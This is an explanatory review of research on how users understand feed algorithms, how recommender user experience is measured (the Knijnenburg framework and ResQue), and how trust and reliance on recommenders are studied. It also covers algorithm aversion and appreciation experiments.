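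It is also unclear how often the tactics work. Someone who visits a friend's page and then sees that friend's next post will take this as confirmation that the tactic worked, although the post might have appeared anyway. The 2015 study relied on what people said they had done and did not record whether their feeds changed.

### How researchers measure awareness and literacy

*Algorithm literacy* is broader than awareness and usually includes understanding what algorithms do and being able to deal with them. A widely cited questionnaire, the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, covers the four topics below, as Gagrčin and colleagues describe it. The statements on the right are invented examples, not items from the scale.

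| Topic | A statement that would fit it |
| --- | --- |
| Content filtering | An algorithm selects the videos that YouTube recommends to me |
| Automated decision-making | It does so without a person approving each choice |
| Interplay between people and algorithms | What I watch changes what it recommends next |
| Ethical considerations | Its recommendations can be biased |

Asking people how aware they are of such facts has a weakness, because the question includes the facts. Someone who had never thought about YouTube's recommendations could read the first statement, find it plausible and claim to have known it.

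Knowledge tests avoid this by marking answers right or wrong, but this requires knowing the right answer. Outsiders rarely do, since companies keep their algorithms secret and change them often. Gagrčin and colleagues counted 102 works that studied what users think about algorithms and only 15 that compared users' knowledge with facts. Those 15 mostly tested points nobody disputes. Tests can therefore identify people who wrongly think that Facebook's feed is the same for everyone or that algorithms are unbiased, but they usually can't assess the beliefs people act on, such as whether a comment counts for more than a like. Even X, which publishes its weights, keeps revising them, so an answer key would soon be out of date.

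Some people know more than they can put into words, which is a further problem for tests and interviews. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, avoided this problem by collecting metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then grouped the metaphors into underlying theories with a second sample of 1,547 people, using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers go together. The method works with large samples, but it shows how people picture a feed, not whether they understand it.

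### Who knows more

The studies in the 2024 review found that awareness tends to be higher among men, younger people and people with more education. These groups are also less likely to hold misconceptions, so at least some of the difference appears to be real, though part of it might come from some groups rating their own awareness more highly.

People who use a platform a lot are more likely to think about its algorithm, but they don't necessarily understand it. The 2015 study suggests that the type of use matters. Participants who knew about Facebook's filter opened the site 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the others, and everyone who knew had used at least one setting to adjust their feed. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, helped by statistics showing that some of their posts reached more people than others. The number of years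 a person had been on Facebook made no noticeable difference to whether they knew.

The review also found that people seem to understand algorithms better if they use several platforms, or if their living or cause depends on visibility. Teaching can also help. In one after-school programme, students experimented with their favourite platforms over 11 sessions, and their understanding improved along the way. Few studies have evaluated such teaching so far.

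### Does knowing more raise trust and satisfaction?

Some of the evidence suggests that knowing about algorithms makes people view them more favourably. One participant in the 2015 study felt "less snubbed" when a post got no response, having learned that many friends had probably never seen it. Another enjoyed Facebook more because the feed no longer seemed cluttered with random information. In Denmark, the people who knew algorithms from their work or studies generally described them as efficient and convenient. They may have thought so before they learned about algorithms, since people who dislike such systems are less likely to take jobs building them.

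There is also contrary evidence. The six people who became less satisfied after the 2015 study worried about what they might be missing, and one no longer trusted the feed to show friends' news. The participant who had misjudged a friendship stopped using Facebook and said she felt she was "being lied to". During the #RIPTwitter protest, users with detailed theories made more specific complaints, though people who joined a protest were bound to be critical.

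What people learn about an algorithm probably matters more than how much they learn. When users discover that a filter exists, they learn that the company has been making choices for them. Bucher's participant Rachel became angry when she learned this from a newspaper. FeedVis also let people inspect the choices. Those who found that Facebook had hidden their friends' birthday wishes to each other had a reason to trust it more, but the woman who found that it had hidden a friend had a reason to trust it less.

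## How is the experience of a recommender measured?

A user can say in an interview that she trusts her feed less after seeing what it hid. To find out whether a software change has that effect on users in general, researchers need measures that work for many people and several systems. For years they mostly compared recommenders on accuracy, meaning how well the software predicts ratings or clicks it has not yet seen. But accuracy proved an unreliable guide to what users think. *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) describes two early comparisons. In one, users rated the most accurate of six algorithms least helpful. In the other, users were most satisfied with the least accurate of five algorithms.

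Researchers still rely on two ways of measuring experience that appeared at about the same time. The framework of Knijnenburg and colleagues is a plan for experiments that trace how a change in the software affects users' perceptions and, through them, their behaviour. ResQue, short for "Recommender systems' Quality of user experience", is a ready-made questionnaire.

### Six parts of an experience

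The framework separates six things that a study can vary, ask about or record. The right-hand column applies them to the film service that prints reasons under its recommendations.

| Part | What it covers | In the film service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective system aspects | What the designers built, such as the algorithm or the layout | Whether the page prints reasons |
| Subjective system aspects | What users perceive of it | Whether subscribers feel they understand why they get particular films |
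| Experience | How users evaluate the process, the system and the outcome | Whether choosing was hard, the service is useful and the film was a good choice |
| Interaction | What users do | Films started, finished and rated |
| Personal characteristics | Lasting traits, such as expertise or general trust in technology | How much a subscriber knows about films |
| Situational characteristics | Circumstances, such as the user's goal or worries about privacy in this system | Whether the subscriber is choosing for a child |

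The first four rows form the main chain. Researchers change one aspect of the software, ask users what they perceive and how they evaluate it, and compare the answers with logged behaviour. Personal and situational characteristics can affect every step after the first. For instance, a film expert may see variety in a list that looks uniform to a newcomer.

The experience row has three parts because a change can improve one and harm another. For example, a longer list might make the service seem more useful but make choosing more tiring.

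### One trial from start to finish

In the first of the framework's six studies, 43 colleagues and partners of a Microsoft research centre spent half an hour on ClipClub, a site of short videos. Eighteen, chosen at random, got recommendations based on their own ratings, and the other 25 got random clips. Everyone then answered several questions on each construct. One item on perceived quality was "The recommended items were well-chosen", and one on the system's effectiveness was "I make better choices with the system".

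The group with personalised recommendations scored 0.70 standard deviations higher on perceived quality than the other group. People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived quality rated both their satisfaction with the chosen clips and the system's effectiveness a little over half a standard deviation higher, on average. Multiplying the two figures gives an indirect effect of personalisation on each rating of between 0.35 and 0.40 standard deviations. The personalised group also watched about 15 clips to the end, compared with 10 in the other group.

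Random clips are easy to beat, as Knijnenburg and colleagues acknowledge, and 43 people are very few for a model with so many relationships. Given the standard error of the first estimate, the true effect on perceived quality could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.24. The participants were also 31 years old on average, while the clips were meant for teenagers. The trial is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of how much personalisation helps.

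### Why less browsing can be a good sign

The researchers were surprised to find that people who clicked on fewer clips and spent less time viewing rated the system as more effective (both correlations were between −0.34 and −0.41). This is probably because recommendations on such a site are an alternative to browsing, so people who get good ones stop searching, open fewer clips and finish more of them.

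A longer trial on the same site, with 95 people in the analysis over 20 days, supports this reading. People who were more satisfied with their choices again clicked on fewer clips and watched more of them to the end. A company that measured only clicks might therefore have concluded that its better system was the worse one.

Knijnenburg, Willemsen and Kobsa (2011) state the rule as "browsing is bad and consumption is good" in *A pragmatic procedure to support the user-centric evaluation of recommender systems*, a practical guide to the framework. They add that it may not hold in every system, and one of the framework's trials suggests a limit. Among 58 users of a catch-up service for BBC television, those who clicked on more of the suggestions in the video player perceived the recommendations as more varied, which was associated with a better opinion of the service. The rule is even harder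 to apply to a feed of short videos, where browsing and watching are largely the same act.

### Why perception and evaluation are kept apart

In this framework, perception is whether users notice a feature, and evaluation is whether it matters to them. Suppose the film service installs a better algorithm and satisfaction stays the same. Subscribers may not have noticed any improvement, or they may have noticed and not cared. A survey that measures only satisfaction cannot distinguish these cases. In the first case the company might try a bigger change, and in the second it should probably work on something else.

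A third possibility is that two effects cancel out. In a controlled experiment, 174 people, mostly recruited from a panel of Dutch students and recent graduates, each chose a film from one of three lists. One list held the five films the algorithm ranked highest for that person, and another held the top 20. The third held the top five plus 15 films from much further down the ranking. On average, people were about equally satisfied with their choice whichever list they saw.

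The other answers explain why. People found the top 20 more varied than the top five, and therefore more attractive, but also harder to choose from, which reduced their satisfaction. They found the padded list less attractive, yet were more satisfied with their choice than the list's attractiveness would predict. Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that the poor films made it easier to justify picking a good one.

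This distinction is difficult to apply to another experiment, with 137 online workers. The researchers made some lists more diverse by mixing genres. Participants did not rate these lists as more diverse, though they did rate a diversified list of popular films as more accurate. Perhaps people don't judge the similarity of films by genre, or perhaps they noticed the variety and the questions failed to pick it up. The results would look the same in either case.

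### A questionnaire for any recommender

Pu, Chen and Hu (2011) developed ResQue, presented in *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems*, as a set of questions that anyone could use to assess a recommender. They collected criteria from earlier studies, asked experts to review the questions and ran a pilot, which left 43 questions. They report that statistical tests then reduced these to 32, although the published list has 31. The questions measure 15 constructs in four layers.

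| Layer | Constructs | A sample item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived system qualities | Accuracy, novelty, diversity, interface adequacy, explanation, information sufficiency, interaction adequacy | "The items recommended to me matched my interests" |
| Beliefs | Ease of use, control, transparency, usefulness | "I understood why the items were recommended to me" |
| Attitudes | Overall satisfaction, confidence and trust | "The recommender can be trusted" |
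| Behavioural intentions | Intention to use, intention to purchase | "I will use this recommender again" |

The layers form a chain, in which perceived qualities lead to beliefs, beliefs to attitudes, and attitudes to intentions. Pu and colleagues tested the chain with answers from 239 people in Europe and Asia in the summer of 2010. These were some of the path coefficients:

| From | To | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
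| Accuracy | Usefulness | 0.57 |
| Novelty | Usefulness | 0.17 |
| Usefulness | Confidence and trust | 0.69 |
| Transparency | Confidence and trust | 0.14 |
| Confidence and trust | Intention to purchase | 0.66 |
| Overall satisfaction | Intention to use | 0.22 |

If the model's causal directions are correct, the effect of accuracy on purchase intention through usefulness and then trust is 0.57 × 0.69 × 0.66, or about 0.26. The effect of transparency through trust is 0.14 × 0.66, or about 0.09. A shop with these estimates would have reason to improve its recommendations before spending much on explaining them.

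### How far to trust the ResQue estimates

That advice depends on some weak measures. Pu and colleagues accepted any construct with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.5, although the usual minimum is 0.7. Three constructs fell between those values: usefulness (0.68), novelty (0.64) and ease of use (0.54). A person could easily agree with one ease-of-use item, "I became familiar with the recommender system very quickly", and not the other, "I easily found the recommended items", and the answers to them correlated at only 0.40.

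Seven of the 15 constructs, including accuracy, transparency and overall satisfaction, are measured with only one question. Alpha can't be calculated for a single question, so the survey provides no measure of how consistently people answered it. One misunderstood word would also affect the construct's whole score.

Some constructs are also nearly the same. One item for usefulness is "The recommender gave me good suggestions", which is hard to separate from the accuracy item about matching the user's interests. Three of the four items under "confidence and trust" concern confidence in the recommendations or in the user's own choice. People who agree with "I am confident I will like the items recommended to me" will tend to say they would buy those items. The 0.57 and the 0.66 may therefore both come partly from asking similar questions twice. Researchers who study trust itself usually ask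 separately about competence, good intentions and honesty.

The sample limits the results further. Pu and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists and offered a prize draw. About three-quarters were aged 21 to 30, 63% were students and 85% were women. Each person chose a site to assess and wrote down at least one of its recommendations as a reminder. Ninety-one people assessed Amazon, 43 YouTube, 32 the Chinese review site Douban and 11 the film database IMDb. A question about buying the recommended items means something different on Amazon and on YouTube. The estimates average over sites that may work differently, and users remember some visits better than others.

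Pu and colleagues describe their paths as causal, although they did not vary anything and surveyed each person only once. Knijnenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to systems, but they too rely on theory for the direction of every step after the first.

The two models even place trust at opposite ends of the user's experience. In the ClipClub trial, users already had some level of trust in technology, and those with more of it worried less about privacy. In ResQue, trust in the recommender results from using it. Both can be true because these are different kinds of trust, but they would be hard to tell apart in a single survey of existing users.

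The last layer of ResQue records intentions, so its results need particular caution. In the ClipClub trial, people's stated intention to rate clips was unrelated to how many they rated, but in the longer trial the two were related. Researchers therefore have to check whether an intention to buy predicts purchases.

### Using the two together

Pu and colleagues objected that the constructs in Knijnenburg and colleagues' framework came from separate studies and that nobody had validated them as a set. Knijnenburg and colleagues replied, in effect, that ResQue leaves out the user's circumstances and doesn't connect users' answers to particular features of the software. RecSysWiki's *Standardization of user-centric evaluation* points out that the framework is meant for comparing versions of a system that differ in a known way, not for giving a single recommender an "experience score".

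The approaches therefore work well together. The film service could show printed reasons to a random half of its subscribers, ask both groups the ResQue items on transparency and trust, and record what they watched. The experiment would provide the comparison that the ResQue survey lacked, using questions that other researchers had already used.

Both also have short versions. Pu and colleagues suggest one question per construct, arguing that the questions within a construct are highly correlated, though this is doubtful for ease of use. Knijnenburg, Willemsen and Kobsa warn that people may interpret a single question differently, but consider one or two enough once longer studies have established the concept. For difficulty of choice, for example, they recommend "Making a choice was an overwhelming task". They advise at least 20 users for each version of the system and an analysis simple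 enough to do in a spreadsheet. Groups of 20 are usually too small to detect anything but a large difference.

### A test of newer algorithms

In *What Are We Optimizing For?*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2024) used both approaches to find out whether users liked algorithms that had scored well on accuracy. They tested four deep-learning models, which use many-layered neural networks, and two older forms of collaborative filtering. In spring 2023 they emailed active users of MovieLens, a film recommender run by academics, and 445 (14% of recipients) replied. Each person saw four lists of 12 films, three from deep-learning models and one from an older method, and answered seven questions about each list. The table gives average scores out of 5.

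| Method | Novelty | Diversity | Transparency | Trust | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVD (older) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| User-based filtering (older) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| NCF (deep learning) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GLocal-K (deep learning) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| BERT4Rec (deep learning) | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| SSE-PT (deep learning) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

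Sun and colleagues conclude that deep-learning models were better than older methods at recommending new or unexpected films but worse on most other measures. The scores suggest a less clear division. SVD, an older method, scored highest of the six models for satisfaction, but NCF, a deep-learning model, came close. The other older method scored barely higher than the remaining three deep-learning models. It is safer to conclude that a model's success on an accuracy benchmark did not guarantee satisfied users.

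They also used the framework's chain to look for a reason. In their path model, lists that seemed less diverse or more surprising also seemed less transparent. Users found less transparent lists less accurate, trusted them less and were less satisfied with them. This can't be the whole explanation, because SSE-PT scored lowest for transparency but among the highest for diversity, although its lists were the most surprising.

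The study has several limitations, most of which Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They measured each quality with a single question. They took each model's settings from its original paper without adjusting them to the new data, and better tuning might have changed how the models ranked. The participants were keen users who judged lists on a form, and the study did not track whether they watched any of the films. The four models date from 2017 to 2021, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems that large services run now.

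### Reuse and revision

A standard questionnaire lets researchers compare results across studies only if they keep its questions unchanged, and they often change them. *UX Remix* (2025) cites a review of 153 papers published between 2019 and 2022 at the main conference on human-computer interaction. Those papers used 85 questionnaires, 71% of which appeared only once, and 55% of the papers altered the questions.

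Recent uses of ResQue follow this pattern. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) cites ResQue as a source for its questionnaire and includes an item on whether the system "accurately identifies violations hidden in images". The item suits a content filter, but the answers can't be compared with those of Pu's Amazon shoppers.

*Multi-view Attention Fusion of Heterogeneous Hypergraph with Dynamic Behavioral Profiling* (2026) used a 15-item version for academic reading and reported an overall alpha of 0.90. Alpha rises with the number of questions, so 15 items can reach 0.90 even if their answers correlate at an average of only 0.38. The questionnaire also covered four dimensions, so a high overall alpha might mean that people who liked the system agreed with everything. The separate alphas for each dimension, all above 0.7, are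 better evidence.

Other researchers now apply stricter tests than Pu and colleagues did. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), which measured choice satisfaction and choice difficulty among other constructs, reported a reliability of at least 0.76 for each. It also checked that each item was more closely tied to its own construct than to any other. Such checks can show that two constructs are less distinct than their names suggest. In the 20-day ClipClub trial, for example, Knijnenburg and colleagues planned to measure fun and effectiveness separately, but the answers were so closely related that they had to merge the two constructs.

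Statistics can't show what respondents thought a question meant. Binst and Smets (2026) investigated this directly in *The Serendiptionnaire* while developing a questionnaire on serendipity, which they define as a lucky encounter with content that is refreshing and enriching. Pu and colleagues had recommended measuring serendipity with ResQue's novelty items because they expected users to confuse the two ideas, and many researchers did so. Binst and Smets object that an unfamiliar item may be of no value to the user.

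Binst and Smets watched 27 people use a familiar service, such as Instagram or Spotify, then asked them to think aloud while answering draft questions. Some did not understand the word "novel", which is in one of ResQue's two novelty items, so Binst and Smets replaced it with wording such as "at least one item I had not seen before". One woman took "outside my typical preferences" to mean things she would rather not see. When asked whether they had come across something unplanned, others answered that they had planned to scroll for entertainment. Many skipped the introduction, even with the researcher sitting beside them.

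The interviews took place in three rounds, with revisions after each, and most of the final items worked as intended. The interviews can't show whether the answers form the separate scales that Binst and Smets propose, which would take a much larger survey. But they do reveal when people misunderstand several similar questions in the same way, which a high alpha would hide.

Another possible test is whether people's questionnaire answers agree with their behaviour. *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026) measured perceived diversity with three items from CRS-Que, a questionnaire for conversational recommenders, and also calculated how varied people's selections were. A difference between the two would show that people can choose a wider range of films without feeling that the system offered one, or the reverse.

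Companies can run this test on a much larger scale by asking about satisfaction inside an app. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a strong correlation between such answers and users' later behaviour, and presents it as evidence that the question is valid. Because the questions interrupt people, they accompany only about 0.5% of video views. Agreement with behaviour is also an awkward standard for a questionnaire, since there would be no reason to ask if the answers always matched the clicks. On ClipClub, the people who clicked least thought the system worked best.

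## How is trust in a recommender measured, and does it match what people do?

Someone trusts a recommender when they are willing to depend on it because they believe it is competent, well-meaning and honest. People may hold only some of these beliefs. A shopper might think that an online shop's recommender knows a lot about cameras but ignore it because they suspect it favours the models that earn the shop the most. Another shopper might trust it completely but buy a camera it never mentioned, because her sister owns one. Researchers therefore try to distinguish four things.

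| | What it means for the shopper | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting beliefs | She thinks the recommender is competent, well-meaning and honest | Ask her |
| Willingness to depend | She would let it help her choose | Ask her |
| Reliance | She acts on its recommendations | Record what she does |
| Trustworthiness | The recommender deserves her trust | Test the system |

The last row is the easiest to confuse with the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, list what a recommender needs to deserve trust, including resistance to fake reviews, protection of personal data and freedom from bias. They also include users' perceptions, and write that a recommender's trustworthiness ultimately depends on those perceptions. That goes too far, because a recommender that secretly sells its top places is untrustworthy even if nobody has noticed.

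### Turning three beliefs into questions

A widely used measure of trust comes from research on shopping advice. Wang and Benbasat (2004), in *Trust and TAM for Online Recommendation Agents*, recruited 120 students who did not own a digital camera. A "virtual advisor" on a website asked them about their needs and recommended cameras. Each student picked one camera for a friend and another for a relative, then rated 11 statements about the advisor from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

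| Belief | What it covers | A sample item | Items | Alpha | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Skill and expertise in the task | "This virtual advisor has good knowledge about digital cameras" | 5 | 0.85 | 5.55 |
| Benevolence | Caring about the user and acting in their interest | "This virtual advisor puts my interest first" | 3 | 0.77 | 6.18 |
| Integrity | Keeping to principles such as honesty | "This virtual advisor provides unbiased product recommendations" | 3 | 0.75 | 6.04 |

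Scores for competence and integrity correlated at only 0.34, so many students rated the advisor higher on one than on the other. The single ResQue item "The recommender can be trusted" would hide this difference, because a shopper who considers a recommender expert but biased has no good answer to it. Wang and Benbasat's later paper, *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs* (2016), examined the causes of the competence belief separately from those of the other two trusting beliefs.

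Benbasat and Wang (2005), in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, conclude that consumers treat these programs as "social actors" and see human characteristics in them. The questionnaire, which asks whether the software is benevolent, can't be strong evidence for this because its wording assumes it. Someone asked whether an advisor keeps her interests "in its mind" has to answer as if it had a mind, and she may be rating the shop behind it instead.

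The 2004 experiment measured willingness to depend on the advisor separately from the three beliefs, using three items about using it as an aid in deciding what to buy. Willingness averaged 7.03, higher than any of the beliefs. Agreeing to use something as an aid commits a person to very little, which makes the high average less surprising. Willingness correlated at 0.48 with perceived competence but only 0.21 with perceived integrity. Doubts about honesty might matter more to people spending their own money. The analysis did not test whether students who trusted the advisor more were more likely to choose the cameras it recommended.

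Some trust scales are much less internally consistent. In *Are You Aware of What You Are Watching?*, a study of video recommendations, Oh and Park (2022) measured 89 South Korean adults' trust in machines with three statements: that machines are more objective than people, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions do not harm others. Cronbach's alpha was 0.56, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.30 between the items. This is unsurprising, because a person can think machines are more objective than people without thinking they make better ethical decisions.

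The low alpha makes one of the study's results hard to interpret. Among people who believed a machine had chosen their videos, those with more trust in machines had a worse opinion of the recommendations. Oh and Park suggest that these people expected a good match to their tastes and were disappointed, since everyone got the same list. That is plausible, but the scale combines three beliefs, and the score does not show which of them was responsible. The scale also measures trust in machines generally, not in this recommender.

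### Measuring what people do

The simplest measure of reliance is the *acceptance rate*, the share of recommendations that people follow. If a subscriber to the film service starts three of ten recommended films, the rate is 30%. But she might have watched two of them without the recommendation. A service that plays the next title automatically will also record an acceptance when a title starts after the viewer has fallen asleep.

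Researchers can also make people *choose between sources*, such as a human forecaster and an algorithm, and pay them according to how accurate their chosen source is. This gives people a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't show how strong their preference is, because someone who barely prefers the human counts the same as someone who would never use the algorithm.

*Weight of advice* measures how far people move towards a recommendation. They give a first answer, see the advice and then give a final answer:

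weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the subscriber expects to rate a film 60 out of 100. The service predicts that she will give it 80, and she revises her estimate to 75. The weight is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the prediction and 1 if she had adopted it. The weight also depends on how far the prediction is from her first estimate, so the same 15-point change would give 0.375 if the service had predicted 100. If the prediction had matched her first estimate, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

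Weight of advice works well for numerical estimates but is hard to use on a feed, where people rarely have an opinion about a post before the recommender shows it to them. Most of the experiments below therefore test algorithms that forecast or estimate something, and applying their results to recommenders takes some care.

### After people see an algorithm fail

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on its causes. In the first, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

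Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group saw 15 rounds of the model's predictions alongside the true results, one saw their own predictions alongside the results, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay over ten more rounds, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

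People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Yet the model was the better bet, earning an average of $1.78 against $1.38. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

The model's advantage in that task was small enough to miss. It was wrong by about 23 percentiles on average and the people by about 27, so anyone watching saw many poor predictions from both. Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, used the easier task of ranking American states by number of airline passengers. People's errors in this task were roughly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it, even when the alternative was another person's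 forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

These experiments also compared what people said with what they did. Participants who had seen the model perform were, on average, about equally confident in its forecasts and the human ones. Their ratings alone might have suggested an even split, but most of them bet on the human. People who were more confident in the model than in the human were more likely to choose it, while most of those who rated the two equally chose the human.

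*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In each of three experiments, all participants saw the same advice, an average of other people's answers. The researchers told half the participants that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from people. The table gives the average weight of advice.

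| Task | Participants | Labelled as an algorithm's | Labelled as people's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues call this *algorithm appreciation*. They asked 119 researchers, mostly reached through a mailing list on judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice.

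The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In a partial replication, Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from the earlier work without first showing them any results. Of these, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who also hadn't seen the model perform, either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. So people may start out willing to use an algorithm and lose confidence when they see its errors.

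### Jokes, houses and chocolate

Recommenders usually have to predict something more personal than airline traffic. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues tested one on jokes, where friends and spouses ought to have an advantage over software. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including couples and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, a post on a recommender-research website that quotes a *Forbes* article.

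*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that a recommender predicted people's reactions better than strangers, friends or family did, yet people were reluctant to rely on it. The system learned from people's reactions and predicted an individual's taste, so it is closer to an ordinary recommender than the systems in the forecasting studies are. People's reluctance to rely on an accurate system contrasts with Logg's experiments, in which the word "algorithm" was enough to make advice more persuasive.

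Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, found that people preferred recommendations from artificial intelligence when they were thinking about practical qualities and from humans when they were thinking about pleasure. The evidence comes from ten experiments with more than 3,000 people, according to the Darden School of Business, where Cian teaches.

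In one experiment, participants chose between a property selected by an estate agent's algorithm and one suggested by a human agent. Of those prompted to think about practical value, 60% chose the algorithm's property, compared with 24% of those prompted to think about how much fun it would be to live there. Participants were responding to whether the suggestion was labelled as an algorithm's or a human's and to the purpose they were given, and they did not have to live in the property they chose.

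The preference for AI on practical purchases reversed when the recommendation had to match a person's unique preferences. This is a problem for recommenders, whose main purpose is to match individual preferences. The resistance to AI on pleasurable purchases disappeared when AI assisted a human instead of replacing one. In a chocolate experiment described by the Darden School of Business, AI narrowed down the options and a human chocolatier made the final recommendation. People trusted that recommendation about as much as one made by a human alone.

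More recent work gives little support to a general preference for either people or algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings that people were about equally divided when given a simple choice between a person and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. An even split can also hide many firm opinions, so designers can't assume that the typical user is neutral.

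### What reconciles the findings

Whether people prefer an algorithm depends a good deal on the alternative. When the alternative was a stranger, 88% of people chose the algorithm, but only 66% chose the same algorithm over themselves. The joke-tellers' friends and the chocolatier were stronger alternatives than an anonymous participant in an online survey. Asking whether people trust algorithms is therefore incomplete without naming the alternative, and a study that doesn't specify it can't be compared with one that does.

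Whether people follow an algorithm also depends on the task, but tasks don't divide neatly into facts and tastes. Logg's participants followed the algorithm on song charts and dating, which both seem like matters of taste. But they were predicting what *other* people would like, with no special knowledge of those people. A person choosing a comedy for herself has, or feels she has, special knowledge of her own taste, and may see less reason to defer.

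People also differ in how well they can judge the quality of a recommendation. Someone who reads a recommended joke knows at once whether it was funny, but a first-time camera buyer may not know for months whether the advice was good. Until then, the buyer has to judge it by the advisor's manner, the label or the shop's reputation. Labels should therefore have the most influence when quality is hard to judge, and visible errors should matter most when it is easy. None of these studies varied how easily people could judge quality while holding the rest constant, so this is an inference from comparing them.

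A less convincing explanation, which Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports as a suggestion, is that Logg and colleagues studied decisions made for other people, while research on aversion studied decisions people made for themselves. But guessing a stranger's weight is not really a decision for anyone, and the admissions task that produced aversion was about other people's success.

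Users of a feed see its mistakes every day and are the best judges of whether they enjoyed a post, which should make them quick to lose trust. But the app seldom offers a human editor as an alternative, so they choose between the feed, searching for themselves and closing the app. They may therefore keep using a recommender they don't trust. Four of the Netflix users interviewed in Belgium thought the service seemed dishonest but were still customers.

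### Differences between people

Some people rely on algorithms more than others. In Logg's photograph experiment, participants who were better with numbers gave algorithmic advice somewhat more weight (a correlation of 0.21), while age made no noticeable difference. In another experiment, 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public made the same forecasts. The public gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

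In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021) tested a hotel recommender with 170 people in the United States. Participants' perceptions of the system and its explanations varied with how methodically they normally made decisions and how readily they considered other people's points of view. Two users with the same experience of a recommender can therefore give it different trust scores.

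There is less evidence on culture. Some researchers have reported less algorithm aversion in India than in the United States and attribute this to India's more collectivist culture. The gap could also come from differences in familiarity with the technology, the quality of the human alternative, or how people tend to answer questionnaires. A simple contrast between the countries would also have to explain why Logg's largely American participants preferred the algorithm.

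### When more trust is worse

Users need *appropriate reliance*, which means following a recommender when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. A company could easily treat a rising trust score as success, but the score doesn't measure whether reliance is appropriate. Imagine that the film service recommends 100 films to each of two subscribers, and each would enjoy 60 of them. Both watch 60. The first picks without much thought and enjoys 36. The second has learned that the service is good at recommending thrillers and very bad at recommending comedies, and enjoys 50. They have the same acceptance rate and might well give the same answers about trust, but the second relies on the service more appropriately.

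People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. For the best accuracy, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of about 1. They gave 0.24 and 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but underweighted its advice by much more.

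Oh and Park interpret their video study as evidence of the opposite danger, uncritical reliance on machines. Half of the 14 recommended videos broke YouTube's guidelines, including some with hate speech or instructions for 3D-printing guns. Participants who believed an algorithm had chosen the list still rated the recommender higher (4.18 on a seven-point scale) than those who believed a human editor had (3.62). This is weaker evidence than Oh and Park's interpretation suggests, because the study measured attitudes and not which videos people accepted. Participants also had only two minutes with the list, and only six of 15 people in a pilot reported seeing seriously inappropriate videos.

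A shop can also raise trust without improving its recommendations. In Wang and Benbasat's model, the path from ease of use to trust was 0.65, much stronger than the path from trust to willingness to depend. If ease of use causes trust, a shop could make a biased advisor more trusted by making its menus easier to use. Human sign-off could have the same effect if the person approves everything the software proposes. Cian has suggested that the travel site TripAdvisor emphasise AI recommendations for business trips and play them down for leisure. This might well increase acceptance, but it would not make the hotels a better match.

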